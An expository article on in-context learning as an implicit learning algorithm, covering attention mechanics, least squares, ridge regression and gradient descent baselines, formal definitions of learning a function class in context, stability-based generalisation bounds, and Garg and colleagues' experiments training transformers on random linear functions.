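# In-context learning as an implicit learning algorithm: hypothesis classes and linear functions

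## In-context learning and the claim that it runs a learning algorithm

In-context learning (ICL) is a trained neural network's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input and apply it to a new case, without any change to its weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next piece of text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with French vocabulary in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", such a model continues with "dog". The two pairs are the prompt examples, and "chien" is the query.

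Ordinary supervised learning would use pairs like these to adjust the weights. In ICL the weights come entirely from pretraining, and whatever the model takes from the examples exists only in the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, so none of it carries over to the next prompt.

Translation is a poor place to find out what the model does with its examples. GPT-3's training text contained plenty of French, so two word pairs may do no more than indicate which of its existing skills to use. Garg and colleagues raise exactly this doubt, and it is one reason why much of the research moved to prompts made of numbers. Here is a small one:

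(1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1, (0, 1) → ?

The rule is "double the first number and subtract the second", so the right answer is −1. This can be written as y = w·x with w = (2, −1), where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the experimenter draws a new w at random for every prompt, this one was almost certainly not in the training data, so the model has to infer the rule, or at least the answer, from the two examples.

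One explanation of in-context learning is that the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, carries out a learning algorithm on the examples. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that the network holds a small model in its activations and trains it on the prompt while processing the prompt. Judging this idea requires knowing what a transformer can compute and what the candidate algorithms would output.

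### What a transformer computes

Current language models, and nearly all the experiments on this question, use a type of network called a transformer. It works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector, or list of numbers. In a language model a token stands for a word or part of a word, while in the numerical experiments it holds the data directly. Garg and colleagues feed in x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on as separate tokens, padding each output with zeros to the length of an input. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, instead stacks each input and its output into one token, with a zero in place of the query's unknown output.

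The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for every vector and adds it to that vector, so early results remain available to later layers. The update combines attention, which moves information between positions, with a small neural network, which transforms each vector separately. Only attention can carry information from the examples to the query.

It works as follows. From the vector at position i, the layer computes three new vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query vector q_i (which has nothing to do with the query x_q of the prompt), a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of position j for position i is the product q_i·k_j, usually divided by a constant to keep it in a convenient range. Standard attention, called softmax attention, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

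a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_r exp(q_i·k_r)

output at i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Both sums run over position i and the positions before it, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The output is a weighted average of the values from the tokens so far. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, compares this operation to a memory in which q_i is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the stored contents.

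Linear attention leaves the exponential and the normalisation out, and uses the scores themselves as weights:

output at i = Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j

Suppose two tokens have scores 1 and −1 and values 3 and 5. Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12 and returns 3.24, and any softmax average of these values lies between 3 and 5. Linear attention can subtract, because it uses the scores themselves as weights, and it returns 1·3 − 1·5 = −2. Its output is also a polynomial in its inputs, which makes it far easier to analyse than softmax attention.

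Softmax attention has the advantage of letting a token retrieve information from specific other tokens, though the computation it requires grows with the square of the prompt's length, according to *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026). But regression algorithms consist largely of multiplications, and Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* that one single-headed layer of softmax attention cannot square a number exactly for all inputs. Many of the theorems in this field concern linear attention and do not automatically hold for the softmax models people use.

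### The candidate algorithms

Write the n prompt inputs as the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and their outputs as a list y. Most of the candidate methods look for a weight vector w that makes Xw close to y. (These are the weights of the task, d numbers that change from prompt to prompt. The transformer's own weights number in the millions and do not change.)

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w with the smallest summed squared error, Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)². When the inputs span all d dimensions there is exactly one such w:

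w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

With fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse does not exist and infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly. If the prompt above held only the example (1, 1) → 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and the true (2, −1) would all fit it. By convention, OLS takes the shortest vector that fits, called the minimum-norm solution. When no example is redundant, this is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which here gives (0.5, 0.5). Akyürek and colleagues point out that a trained model might make the same choice because, if the weights in pretraining come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the shortest vector that fits is also the best guess.

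Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, so that the solution becomes

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero. It has an exact justification in Bayesian statistics, where one starts from a prior distribution over possible answers and updates it with data. Let each entry of w come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and let each output carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². The average of w, given the examples, is then the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ², and no other method has a smaller expected squared error. Noisy data call for a large λ, and as the noise goes to zero ridge turns into minimum-norm OLS.

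Gradient descent (GD) reaches a solution by small corrections. On the loss L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)², one step of size η is

w_new = w − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y)

Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, and the prediction for the query is (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q). This sums the example outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query, so it has the same form as the linear attention sum above. With a small enough η, repeated steps from zero converge to the OLS solution.

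Nearest neighbour, finally, fits no weights at all. It copies the output of the example whose input lies closest to the query.

### Two examples, four answers

For the small prompt from the beginning, XᵀX has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy = (3, 1). These are enough to compute each method's answer to the query (0, 1).

| Method | Fitted weights | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | (2, −1) | −1 |
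| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| One step of GD from zero, η = 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | none | 1 |

Only OLS recovers the true answer. Ridge's λ of 1 would be right if the noise had the same variance as the weights, but this prompt has no noise, so the error here doesn't show that ridge is a worse method. After one step, gradient descent's prediction is further from the truth than its starting prediction of zero, because it has not yet corrected for the overlap between the two inputs. After twenty steps, the prediction is about −0.98.

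A transformer that answers −1 here is behaving like OLS and unlike the other three methods. A query such as (1, 0), which repeats the first example, would be less informative, because OLS and nearest neighbour both give 2 and a model that did the same could be using either. Agreement with a method is evidence for that method only on prompts where the other methods give different answers.

The example also shows that a match on one query can easily mislead. A second step of gradient descent moves the weights to (1.25, 0), so the prediction for (0, 1) becomes 0, exactly as with ridge. But for the query (1, 0), ridge predicts 1 and the two steps predict 1.25. A lesser problem is that the step size η can be interpreted only if the loss is known. Liu and colleagues define the loss without the factor 1/n, as many authors do. On that loss, one step with η = 1 predicts 1 for (0, 1), which is the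 nearest neighbour's answer.

### Why linear regression

Researchers study in-context learning on linear functions because they already know the best possible solutions, which they don't for tasks such as translation. According to Zhao, least squares recovers w exactly when there is no noise and there are enough examples, ridge regression is optimal under Gaussian weights and noise, and gradient descent is the natural approximation when computation is limited. Researchers can therefore compare a model's error with the lowest error any method could achieve, and its individual predictions with those of a named method.

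The experimenter also controls the distributions of w and of the inputs, the noise, and the number of examples, and can generate as many new tasks as needed. In the experiment that began this line of work, Garg and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on random linear functions and found its error comparable to that of least squares.

The problem is also nontrivial for the network. The function to be learned is linear in the query, but the estimate of w depends on the prompt through a matrix inverse to which every example contributes, so no fixed linear map from the prompt to the answer will work. Regression prompts contain no language, however, so a finding about them does not by itself extend to language.

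### Three strengths of the claim

Some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. The central hypothesis of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) is that the forward pass implements ICL through gradient-based optimisation of an inner loss built from the data in the prompt. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes the more general view, that the forward pass implements some learning procedure, as influential. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), reviewing open problems in statistics in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call the version with one gradient step per layer "still-debated". *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) judges the theory unsettled even for the function classes on which ICL succeeds, and mentions a rival account in which the model infers structure from the examples without executing any algorithm.

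Part of the disagreement goes away once one separates three things that "the model runs algorithm A" can mean.

1. On familiar prompts, of the kind used in pretraining, the model's predictions match those of A.
2. The predictions go on matching on unfamiliar prompts, with inputs, weights or noise of a kind that pretraining did not include.
3. The model's internal steps are the steps of A.

Showing that a transformer's predictions match those of OLS on familiar prompts does not show that they match on other prompts. If every input in pretraining had a zero as its second coordinate, a program that ignored that coordinate and fit only the first would agree with OLS on every pretraining prompt. On the two-example dataset, the program would fit 1 → 2 and 1 → 1 with a weight of 1.5 and predict 0 for the query, where OLS predicts −1. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran a similar test in *Transformers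 Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained transformers on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on the whole space, where the transformers failed and OLS did not.

Even if a transformer's predictions matched an algorithm's on every possible prompt, the transformer might not be running that algorithm, because different procedures can compute the same function. One can compute the OLS answer by running gradient descent to convergence, inverting a matrix directly, or updating a running inverse as each example arrives. Hill and colleagues note that training a linear model by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to its inputs can be equivalent to ridge regression. Transformers may also use different procedures for the same task. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports trained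 models that relied mainly on one hand-designed method, which computes the least-squares estimate using the network's normalisation step, but that also had some other mechanism for improving the fit. It concludes that even this very small architecture may allow several types of solver.

Telling such procedures apart takes evidence from inside the network. After comparing predictions, Akyürek and colleagues therefore look in the activations for intermediate quantities that the algorithms would need, such as Xᵀy. They borrow this distinction from the cognitive scientist David Marr. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises Marr's levels of analysis as what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised.

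A proof by construction gives particular weights with which a transformer would carry out an algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues do this for a step of gradient descent and for a ridge update that takes in one example, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) does it for the closed-form least-squares solution in masked linear attention. These proofs show that a transformer can implement such algorithms, but not that training ever finds those weights. They therefore leave all three versions of the claim open, though discussions often count them as support.

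A model's failure on unfamiliar prompts is strong evidence that it isn't running OLS, which works the same way wherever the inputs lie, but weaker evidence that it isn't running some iterative procedure. Zhao describes transformers that implement gradient descent with a learned preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each step to suit the inputs common in pretraining. Such a model would take real optimisation steps on every prompt but could still do badly when the inputs change, because the rescaling would no longer suit them.

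## Defining what it means to learn a class of functions from a prompt

The claim that a transformer learns linear functions in context is incomplete unless it specifies which linear functions, which inputs and how much error. Several definitions specify these, but researchers use the term "hypothesis class" in two ways. Some mean the class of functions from which the experimenter draws the rule behind each prompt, while others mean the class of predictors that the model can produce in response to a prompt. These classes can differ. For example, nearest neighbour produces a step function even when the data come from a linear rule.

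### The class from which the rule comes

The definition most of this field uses comes from Garg and colleagues, whose framework Maleki and colleagues call particularly influential. Let D_F be a distribution over the functions in a class F, and D_X a distribution over inputs. To build a prompt P, draw one function f from D_F, draw the example inputs and the query independently from D_X, and compute the outputs with f. A model M in-context learns F up to error ε, with respect to (D_F, D_X), if

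E[ℓ(M(P), f(x_q))] ≤ ε

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared error and the average runs over functions, inputs and queries.

The definition does not mention transformers or training, and Garg and colleagues stress that learning a class in context is a property of the model alone, regardless of how it was produced. OLS qualifies without any pretraining, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) call it an "in-context learner" for linear models in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They argue that a trained model is unusual because its learning algorithm is itself the solution of an optimisation problem over prompts. They define this property separately, calling a model "trained on in-context examples" if its weights minimise the expected loss over prompts of some fixed length.

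The definition of learning also involves the number of examples. A model learns the class up to a floor e₀ if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a length n(ε) such that the expected loss is at most e₀ + ε at every prompt length of n(ε) or more. The floor allows for models too simple to represent the class and for data that no function in the class fits exactly.

A model that learns linear functions in context by this definition could be running either OLS or one step of gradient descent, even though the two can need very different numbers of examples. Suppose the inputs and weights are Gaussian in 20 dimensions, all with unit variance, and there is no noise. Predicting zero every time then gives an expected squared error of 20. OLS has no error from 20 examples on, so its floor is 0 and n(ε) is 20 for every ε. One step of gradient descent from zero, with step size 1, has an expected error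 of d(d+1)/n, which is 420/n. Its floor is also 0, but it needs 2,100 examples to bring the error down to 0.2.

Whether a method learns a function class can also depend on the input distribution D_X. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the inputs have covariance Λ, the one-step prediction approaches x_qᵀΛw instead of x_qᵀw as examples accumulate. If ten of the 20 coordinates have variance 2, the method overestimates those ten weights by a factor of two however long the prompt is. The error floor rises to 20, compared with an error of 30 from predicting zero.

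### What an average leaves out

Garg and colleagues describe their aim as learning "most" functions in a class, and a low average error roughly ensures this. If the mean error is ε, then by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of prompts can have an error above 10ε. But the definition does not restrict which prompts those are. Under a Gaussian distribution, weight vectors with a single nonzero entry have probability zero, so a model could fail on every function that uses only one coordinate and its average error would be the same.

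How common a task was in pretraining also affects how quickly a model can learn it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that an ideal Bayesian learner's speed depends on log 1/π(θ*), where π(θ*) is the weight that pretraining gave to the true task. This logarithm is twice as large for a task with weight one in a million as for a task with weight one in a thousand. If the task has weight zero, the error may not vanish.

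One remedy is to demand good performance under many test distributions at once. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves a guarantee that holds uniformly over all test distributions within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the pretraining distribution. This divergence measures the average squared relative difference between two sets of probabilities. It is infinite if the test distribution gives positive probability to tasks that pretraining could never produce, so the guarantee covers changes in how often familiar kinds of task appear, but not entirely new kinds of task.

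A single number ε also mixes up two sources of error. With 15 examples in the 20-dimensional problem above, no method can have an expected error below 5, because five directions of w remain unknown. A model with an error of 5.2 is then close to perfect, although 5.2 would be a dismal result with 25 examples. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two parts for squared loss:

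ICL risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance, here 5, is the uncertainty that the examples leave about the function, and is the same for every model. The Bayes gap, here 0.2, is this model's extra error compared with the best possible predictor. Only the gap is evidence about how well the model learns. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the bound's penalty on the gap is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

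### A guarantee for every task

All these definitions fit a model trained on prompts made of labelled pairs. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) objects that language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text, without such training, and that real prompts are often unstructured and may have no labels.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had already proposed a definition that deals with the first half of this objection. It adapts PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard framework of learning theory. A language model pretrained on text receives k input-label pairs joined by newlines, followed by a query, and its answer is the label it gives the highest probability. A set of tasks is in-context learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough pretraining data and prompt examples ensure that, for each task in the set, with probability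 at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate is within ε of the lowest any classifier could achieve. Learning is efficient if the required amount of pretraining data and number of prompt examples grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

This is a promise about each task instead of an average over tasks, and comparing with the best achievable error rate removes the ambiguity about the floor. Wies and colleagues prove that it holds efficiently under these assumptions:

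- The pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, each with at least some minimum probability, and the model has learned the distribution of this text closely.
- Text before and after a newline is nearly independent within a task, and every token always has some minimum probability.
- The tasks differ enough from one another, and the correct label beats its rivals by a sufficient margin.

The proof compares the prompt's probability under the true task with its probability under each of the others. Because the examples are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong task to its probability under the true one shrinks exponentially with k. As k grows, the true task soon dominates the model's prediction, and the model answers as it learned to for that task in pretraining.

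The result holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone are enough to identify the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is more about identifying a task than about learning it. In regression on random linear functions, by contrast, the inputs carry no information about the weight vector w, so scrambling the outputs would make the task impossible.

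Their theorem does not apply to that problem. If every task has a probability of at least 0.001, there can be at most a thousand tasks, whereas a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors has infinitely many, each with probability zero. They leave open the case of tasks missing from pretraining. The theorem is good support for the view that language models look up known tasks, but it can't show that a model learns a new function from its prompt.

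### The class the model can produce

Now fix the examples S and let only the query vary. The transformer becomes an ordinary function of one input:

f_S(x) = TF(S, x)

A different prompt gives a different function, and the set of all the functions obtainable in this way is the model's hypothesis class. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, call the map from S to f_S an algorithm. Changing the transformer's weights changes this map, so an architecture defines a whole set 𝒜 of algorithms, one for each setting of its weights. Pretraining on T tasks with n examples each is then a search through 𝒜 for the algorithm with the smallest average loss

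(1/nT) Σ_t Σ_i ℓ(y_ti, f_{S_t,i−1}(x_ti))

where S_t,i−1 stands for the first i − 1 examples of task t.

| Set | A member of the set | How a member is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Function class F | The rule behind one prompt, such as x → w·x | The experimenter draws it from D_F |
| Hypothesis class | A predictor f_S | The prompt examples determine it |
| Algorithm class 𝒜 | A map from S to f_S | Pretraining selects it |

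Li and colleagues note that this description loses no generality. Any function of two arguments can be rewritten as a map from the first argument to a function of the second, so every model implements a learning algorithm in this sense. A network that outputs 7 for every prompt runs the algorithm "return the constant function 7", and a lookup table of memorised prompts also counts. The description therefore provides no evidence about a model's mechanism, and no experiment could show that a model doesn't fit it.

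The claim gains content once we restrict what f_S may be or how it may depend on S. If the claim is that f_S is always linear, then f_S(a + b) must equal f_S(a) + f_S(b) for any two queries a and b, which we can check from the model's outputs alone. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent pass this test. Nearest neighbour fails it on the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1, because it predicts 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), but 1 rather than 3 for their sum, (1, 1).

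Other restrictions concern the examples. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines a predictor as a function of the query and the empirical distribution of the examples, which is the proportion in which each pair occurs. The prediction therefore can't depend on the order of the examples or on their number, so writing every example twice leaves it unchanged. OLS meets both conditions. Ridge regression with a fixed λ fails the second, because doubling the data weakens the penalty relative to the fit, so the definition excludes the optimal method for noisy regression. A stronger restriction is that the network first extracts a rule from S and only then applies it to the query. Checking this requires testing the network's internal activations.

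### Stability

Li and colleagues restrict 𝒜 with a stability condition from classical learning theory. An algorithm is K-stable if replacing one of the m examples in a prompt with any other pair changes its expected loss on a new query by at most K/m. Predicting the average of the example outputs is stable if the outputs are bounded, because each output has a weight of only 1/m. Copying the last output is not stable, because replacing the last example can change the prediction completely, however large m is.

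They prove that a transformer satisfies the condition if its weights are small enough. Let the tokens have length at most 1, and let Γ limit the size of the attention weights, so that no attention score exceeds Γ/2 in size. With further limits on the value matrices and the small networks in each layer, a transformer of D layers is stable with

K = 2L((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D

where L bounds how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The dependence on depth is exponential because a change in one token spreads to others in every layer and may grow each time. Li and colleagues consider this tolerable, as typical transformers are not very deep and versions of GPT-2 and BERT have between 12 and 48 layers.

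For Γ = 1 and 12 layers, the factor ((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D is about 670 million, so the prompt would need over 300 million examples before the theorem limited the change in the output more tightly than the model's normalisation already does. With Γ = 0.1 the factor is about 10, but then no token can receive more than about 11% more attention than another, and each layer does little more than average its inputs. The theorem also leaves out the step in which a real transformer adds each layer's update to its input.

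Some limit on attention is unavoidable, however. Li and colleagues construct a prompt in which one example matches the query token and the others are unrelated to it. Once Γ reaches roughly the logarithm of the prompt length, attention concentrates on the match, and changing that example changes the output by at least a third as much, no matter how long the prompt is. Softmax attention is good at retrieving a particular token, and the theorem does not cover models that rely heavily on such retrieval.

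Trained models seem to be far more stable than the bound suggests. Li and colleagues took GPT-2-style networks trained on four function classes, including linear functions and decision trees, and replaced the first example with a random input whose label had the wrong sign. Beyond a certain prompt length, the damage to the predictions shrank as the prompt grew. They could not show that it shrank as fast as 1/m, and a random replacement is milder than the worst case in the definition. Models trained on noiseless linear data were most vulnerable when the number of examples was close to the dimension, where an exact fit is most sensitive to errors. Training with noisy outputs made them more stable, probably because the optimal method is then ridge regression.

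### From training tasks to new tasks

Stability matters here because of what it implies about the amount of pretraining data. The T tasks are independent, so an error of order 1/√T is easy to prove. The n losses within one prompt are not independent, as every example influences all the later predictions. Li and colleagues handle this by revealing the examples one at a time. If the algorithm is stable, each new example can shift the expected average loss of the prompt by at most about (1 + K log n)/n, and a standard inequality for sums of such small steps does the rest. For a loss between 0 and 1, and leaving aside constants and further logarithms, the result is

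excess risk ≤ (1 + K log n) √(dim(𝒜)/(nT))

where dim(𝒜) is the number of trainable weights. The error falls as 1/√(nT), as if all nT examples were independent.

The bound is useful because it predicts that training on every position of the prompt helps. An experiment on linear regression supports this prediction. Models trained on all 40 positions learned the task, while models trained on only ten of them, such as positions 31 to 40, failed even at those positions. The bound's numerical value is of little use. With the network's 9.5 million weights, 40 examples per prompt and 6.4 million tasks, the square-root term is 0.19, and this is then multiplied by a factor that may be enormous.

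The excess risk in this theorem is measured on new examples from the same T tasks the model trained on. It is averaged over those tasks and over prompt lengths, and is relative to the best algorithm in 𝒜, which might be poor. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee by memorising T weight vectors and using the prompt only to find the one that fits. Li and colleagues describe a method of this kind, which needs only about log T examples to pick the right vector.

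For unseen tasks they prove a separate, weaker bound of order √(dim(𝒜)/T). It requires the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and it again controls only an average. The bound does not depend on the prompt length n, because more examples of the training tasks give no information about unseen tasks. With the numbers above, the bound is about 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the loss is at most 1.

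Their experiments gave much better results than this. For linear functions in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, the error on new tasks depended on the ratio d²/T and hardly at all on the size of the network, even when the number of weights varied 64-fold. When each training task had only one prompt, the errors on old and new tasks were almost identical. A gap appeared only when the model trained on many prompts from each task and could overfit to the tasks. Garg and colleagues draw a new function for every training prompt, so their setup matches the case with almost no gap.

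Wakayama and Suzuki's more recent theory addresses new tasks directly. For N pretraining prompts of length n, each with its own function, they bound the Bayes gap by an approximation error plus terms of order m/(nN) + 1/N, where m is now the number of features the network computes. Longer prompts do not reduce the 1/N term, so the same limit applies here. Their result holds for transformers that, unlike real ones, attend equally to all examples.

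The posterior variance remains however large N becomes. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) explains that more training tasks make it easier to select a procedure, but the n examples in the prompt are still the only information about the new function. Pretraining can nevertheless help the model predict more accurately from those examples. In the setting of *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, where tasks share structure, the error after enough pretraining falls roughly as n^(−1/3), and the exponent does not worsen as the dimension grows.

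### Describing the class in the prompt

In all the work so far, the model has to learn the function class during pretraining. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) instead puts a description of the class in the prompt, as a stand-in for the instructions people give language models. The experimenter draws the rule from this class, and the model should pick its answer from the same class.

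Suppose there are three inputs and the prompt lists three candidate rules: A gives them the labels 0, 0, 1, B gives 0, 1, 0, and C gives 1, 1, 0. A single example showing that the first input has label 1 leaves only C, so the other two labels must be 1 and 0. Without the list, four of the eight possible rules would still fit the example, and the other two labels could be any combination of 0 and 1.

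The main experiment used five inputs and two labels, which makes 32 possible rules. Lin and colleagues set 16 of them aside and formed classes of eight from the other 16. They used 12,358 of the 12,870 possible classes for training and the remaining 512 for testing. Each prompt listed the eight rules under randomly assigned index tokens and then gave five labelled examples. The model had to name the correct rule. In the tests, the examples came from the smallest set that singles it out.

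Accuracy on the 512 new classes was close to 1.00. The model had trained on every other combination of the same 16 rules, but training on as few as 4 to 16 classes also gave near-perfect results. On classes built from the other 16 rules, which were absent from training, accuracy was between 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 0.125 for guessing. The model can therefore largely use a class described to it for the first time, though less reliably when the rules are also new.

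To measure the value of the description, Lin and colleagues trained models with and without it on a smaller problem, with four inputs and classes of four rules. After three examples, the models predicted the next label with about 0.95 accuracy with the description and 0.8 without it. Three random examples include the query's own input 58% of the time, so if the label is a coin flip the rest of the time, the best possible accuracy without the description is 0.79, about what the model achieved. The description helped by supplying information that the examples did not contain.

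The description also made variety in pretraining more valuable. With six inputs, training on 32 rules instead of 8 raised accuracy on unseen rules after ten examples from 0.80 to about 0.99 with the description, and from 0.80 to 0.90 without it. The 0.90 is again close to the highest accuracy possible without the description, which is 0.92 by the same reasoning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes are finite and their labels binary, and that real instructions seldom list every candidate rule. An instruction such as "Translate into Korean" narrows the possibilities only if the model has already learned what translation is.

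## Training a transformer on linear functions and measuring its error

Garg and colleagues define learning linear functions in context in terms of a transformer's average error on new prompts. They measured this error for functions of 20 variables, and most later experiments are variations on their design.

### The training setup

Each training prompt contains 41 inputs x and their noiseless outputs y = w·x. The inputs and the weight vector w are drawn from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, with a new w for each prompt.

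The network receives the inputs and the outputs, each padded with 19 zeros, as 82 alternating tokens. One learned linear map then turns every token into the 256 numbers that the network works with. At the position of each input x_i, a dot product with another learned vector converts the network's final activation into a prediction ŷ_i. Attention looks only backwards, so ŷ_i can depend only on x_i and the i − 1 pairs before it. One forward pass therefore gives 41 predictions, based on anything from 0 to 40 examples, and training lowers their average squared error:

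loss = (1/41) Σ_i (ŷ_i − y_i)²

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million weights |
| Starting point | Random weights, with no training on text |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0001, no dropout |
| Training length | 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts each |
| Time | About 7 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card |

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Dropout switches off random parts of a network to prevent overfitting, which is not a risk here because no prompt repeats. Training follows a curriculum, with shorter and simpler prompts for the first 30,000 steps.

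### Error on new prompts

Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so that always predicting zero gives an average error of 1. Over 1,280 new prompts, the transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Ordinary least squares has an expected error of 1 − n/20 after n examples, up to n = 20, and no error from then on. No method can do better, and the transformer's error stayed close to this minimum throughout.

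The transformer's predictions were off by about 14% of the typical size of an output after 20 examples and by 2.4% after 40. From 20 examples on, the prompt determines w exactly, so all of this error is the Bayes gap. The gap is larger at 20 examples, probably because X is then a square matrix that is sometimes nearly singular, so small inaccuracies in the computation cause large errors in w.

The weaker baselines were methods that might be easier for a transformer to compute than a matrix inverse. One step of gradient descent from zero with step size 1 has an expected error of 21/n on this scale with n examples. It therefore needs more than 21 examples to beat a constant prediction of zero, and at 40 examples its error is still 0.53, almost 900 times the transformer's. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest neighbours also did far worse than the transformer. The model must therefore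 be doing something more elaborate than either method.

### The check against memorisation

The transformer is much more accurate than it probably could be by storing the 32 million weight vectors it saw in training and using the prompt to find the one that fits best. To estimate how well that method could work, Garg and colleagues drew 32 million random vectors and 500 test vectors, and found the closest of the 32 million to each test vector. Using it in place of the true w gave an average error of 0.216, over 300 times the transformer's error at 40 examples. The error is this large because most of the 20-dimensional space is far from all 32 million vectors.

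This calculation favours the memorisation hypothesis because it assumes that the model always finds the best vector. It also ignores storage, although the vectors contain 640 million numbers and the network has only 9.5 million weights. In a further experiment, a model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors still came close to the original model's accuracy, even though the best of those vectors would give an error of 0.505.

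The check rules out copying a single stored vector, but not combining several. Any 20 linearly independent vectors can be combined to produce any w, so a model could store 20 of them and find the right coefficients for each prompt. But finding those coefficients from the examples is itself a regression problem, so such a model would still be learning from its prompt.

### Varying the query

It is hard to tell from a low average error what function the model applies to the query. Garg and colleagues therefore fixed the examples and moved the query along a random line through the origin. With 20 or 40 examples, the prediction closely followed the true linear function when the query's length was typical of the training inputs. The error grew little when they doubled the query's length or divided it by up to 16, and it grew slowly beyond those limits.

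Ten examples are too few to determine w, so the best estimate is the projection of w onto the space that the inputs span, which is also the minimum-norm OLS solution. The transformer's predictions followed the projected function.

A second test uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which measures how fast the prediction changes with each coordinate of the query. For a linear predictor, this gradient is the fitted weight vector, so it shows the weights the model is in effect using. Over 1,280 prompts, the gradient's direction matched the projection of w almost perfectly at every number of examples. With 20 or more examples, that projection equals w.

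Nearest neighbour would fail this test because its prediction is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ridge regression with a small penalty would pass, as would gradient descent after enough steps. The test compares only directions, so it would not detect if the model's implicit weights were all 10% too small, though the low prediction error makes that unlikely.

### The curriculum

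Training starts with prompts of 11 pairs in which only the first five coordinates of each input are nonzero. Every 2,000 steps, the inputs gain one nonzero coordinate and the prompts gain two pairs, until they reach the full 20 coordinates and 41 pairs after 30,000 steps. In 20 or more dimensions, this curriculum often produced an accurate model four times faster than training without it. In 50 dimensions, none of the runs without a curriculum made any progress in 500,000 steps, while those with one came close to the lowest possible loss.

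Because of the curriculum, about 6% of the training prompts did not come from the standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, which could affect claims about what the model can do with unfamiliar inputs. However, models trained in 20 dimensions without the curriculum were about as accurate, and did slightly better when the test inputs varied far more in some directions than in others.

Later work suggests that the curriculum mainly speeds up training. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) compares training with and without a curriculum on a mixture of 10- and 20-dimensional regression problems. Without it, the transformer took much longer but eventually reached the same least-squares solution on the simpler problems. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a similar schedule for nonlinear functions that increases only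 the prompt length, up to 40 examples after about 30,000 steps.

### The plateau before the loss drops

Without a curriculum, the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls sharply. In Garg and colleagues' runs, the length of this plateau varied widely between random seeds and tended to increase with the dimension.

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that while the loss is on a plateau, the model outputs something close to the best prediction that ignores the examples. If the weight vector w has mean μ, this prediction is μ·x, which is zero when μ is zero. When the model was trained on several function classes at once, it already used the examples during the plateau to identify the class, but not yet to work out which function in the class had produced them. The model therefore starts to infer w only when the loss drops. The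 change inside the network may be less sudden. On other algorithmic tasks, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that attention gradually moved towards the right tokens before the loss fell.

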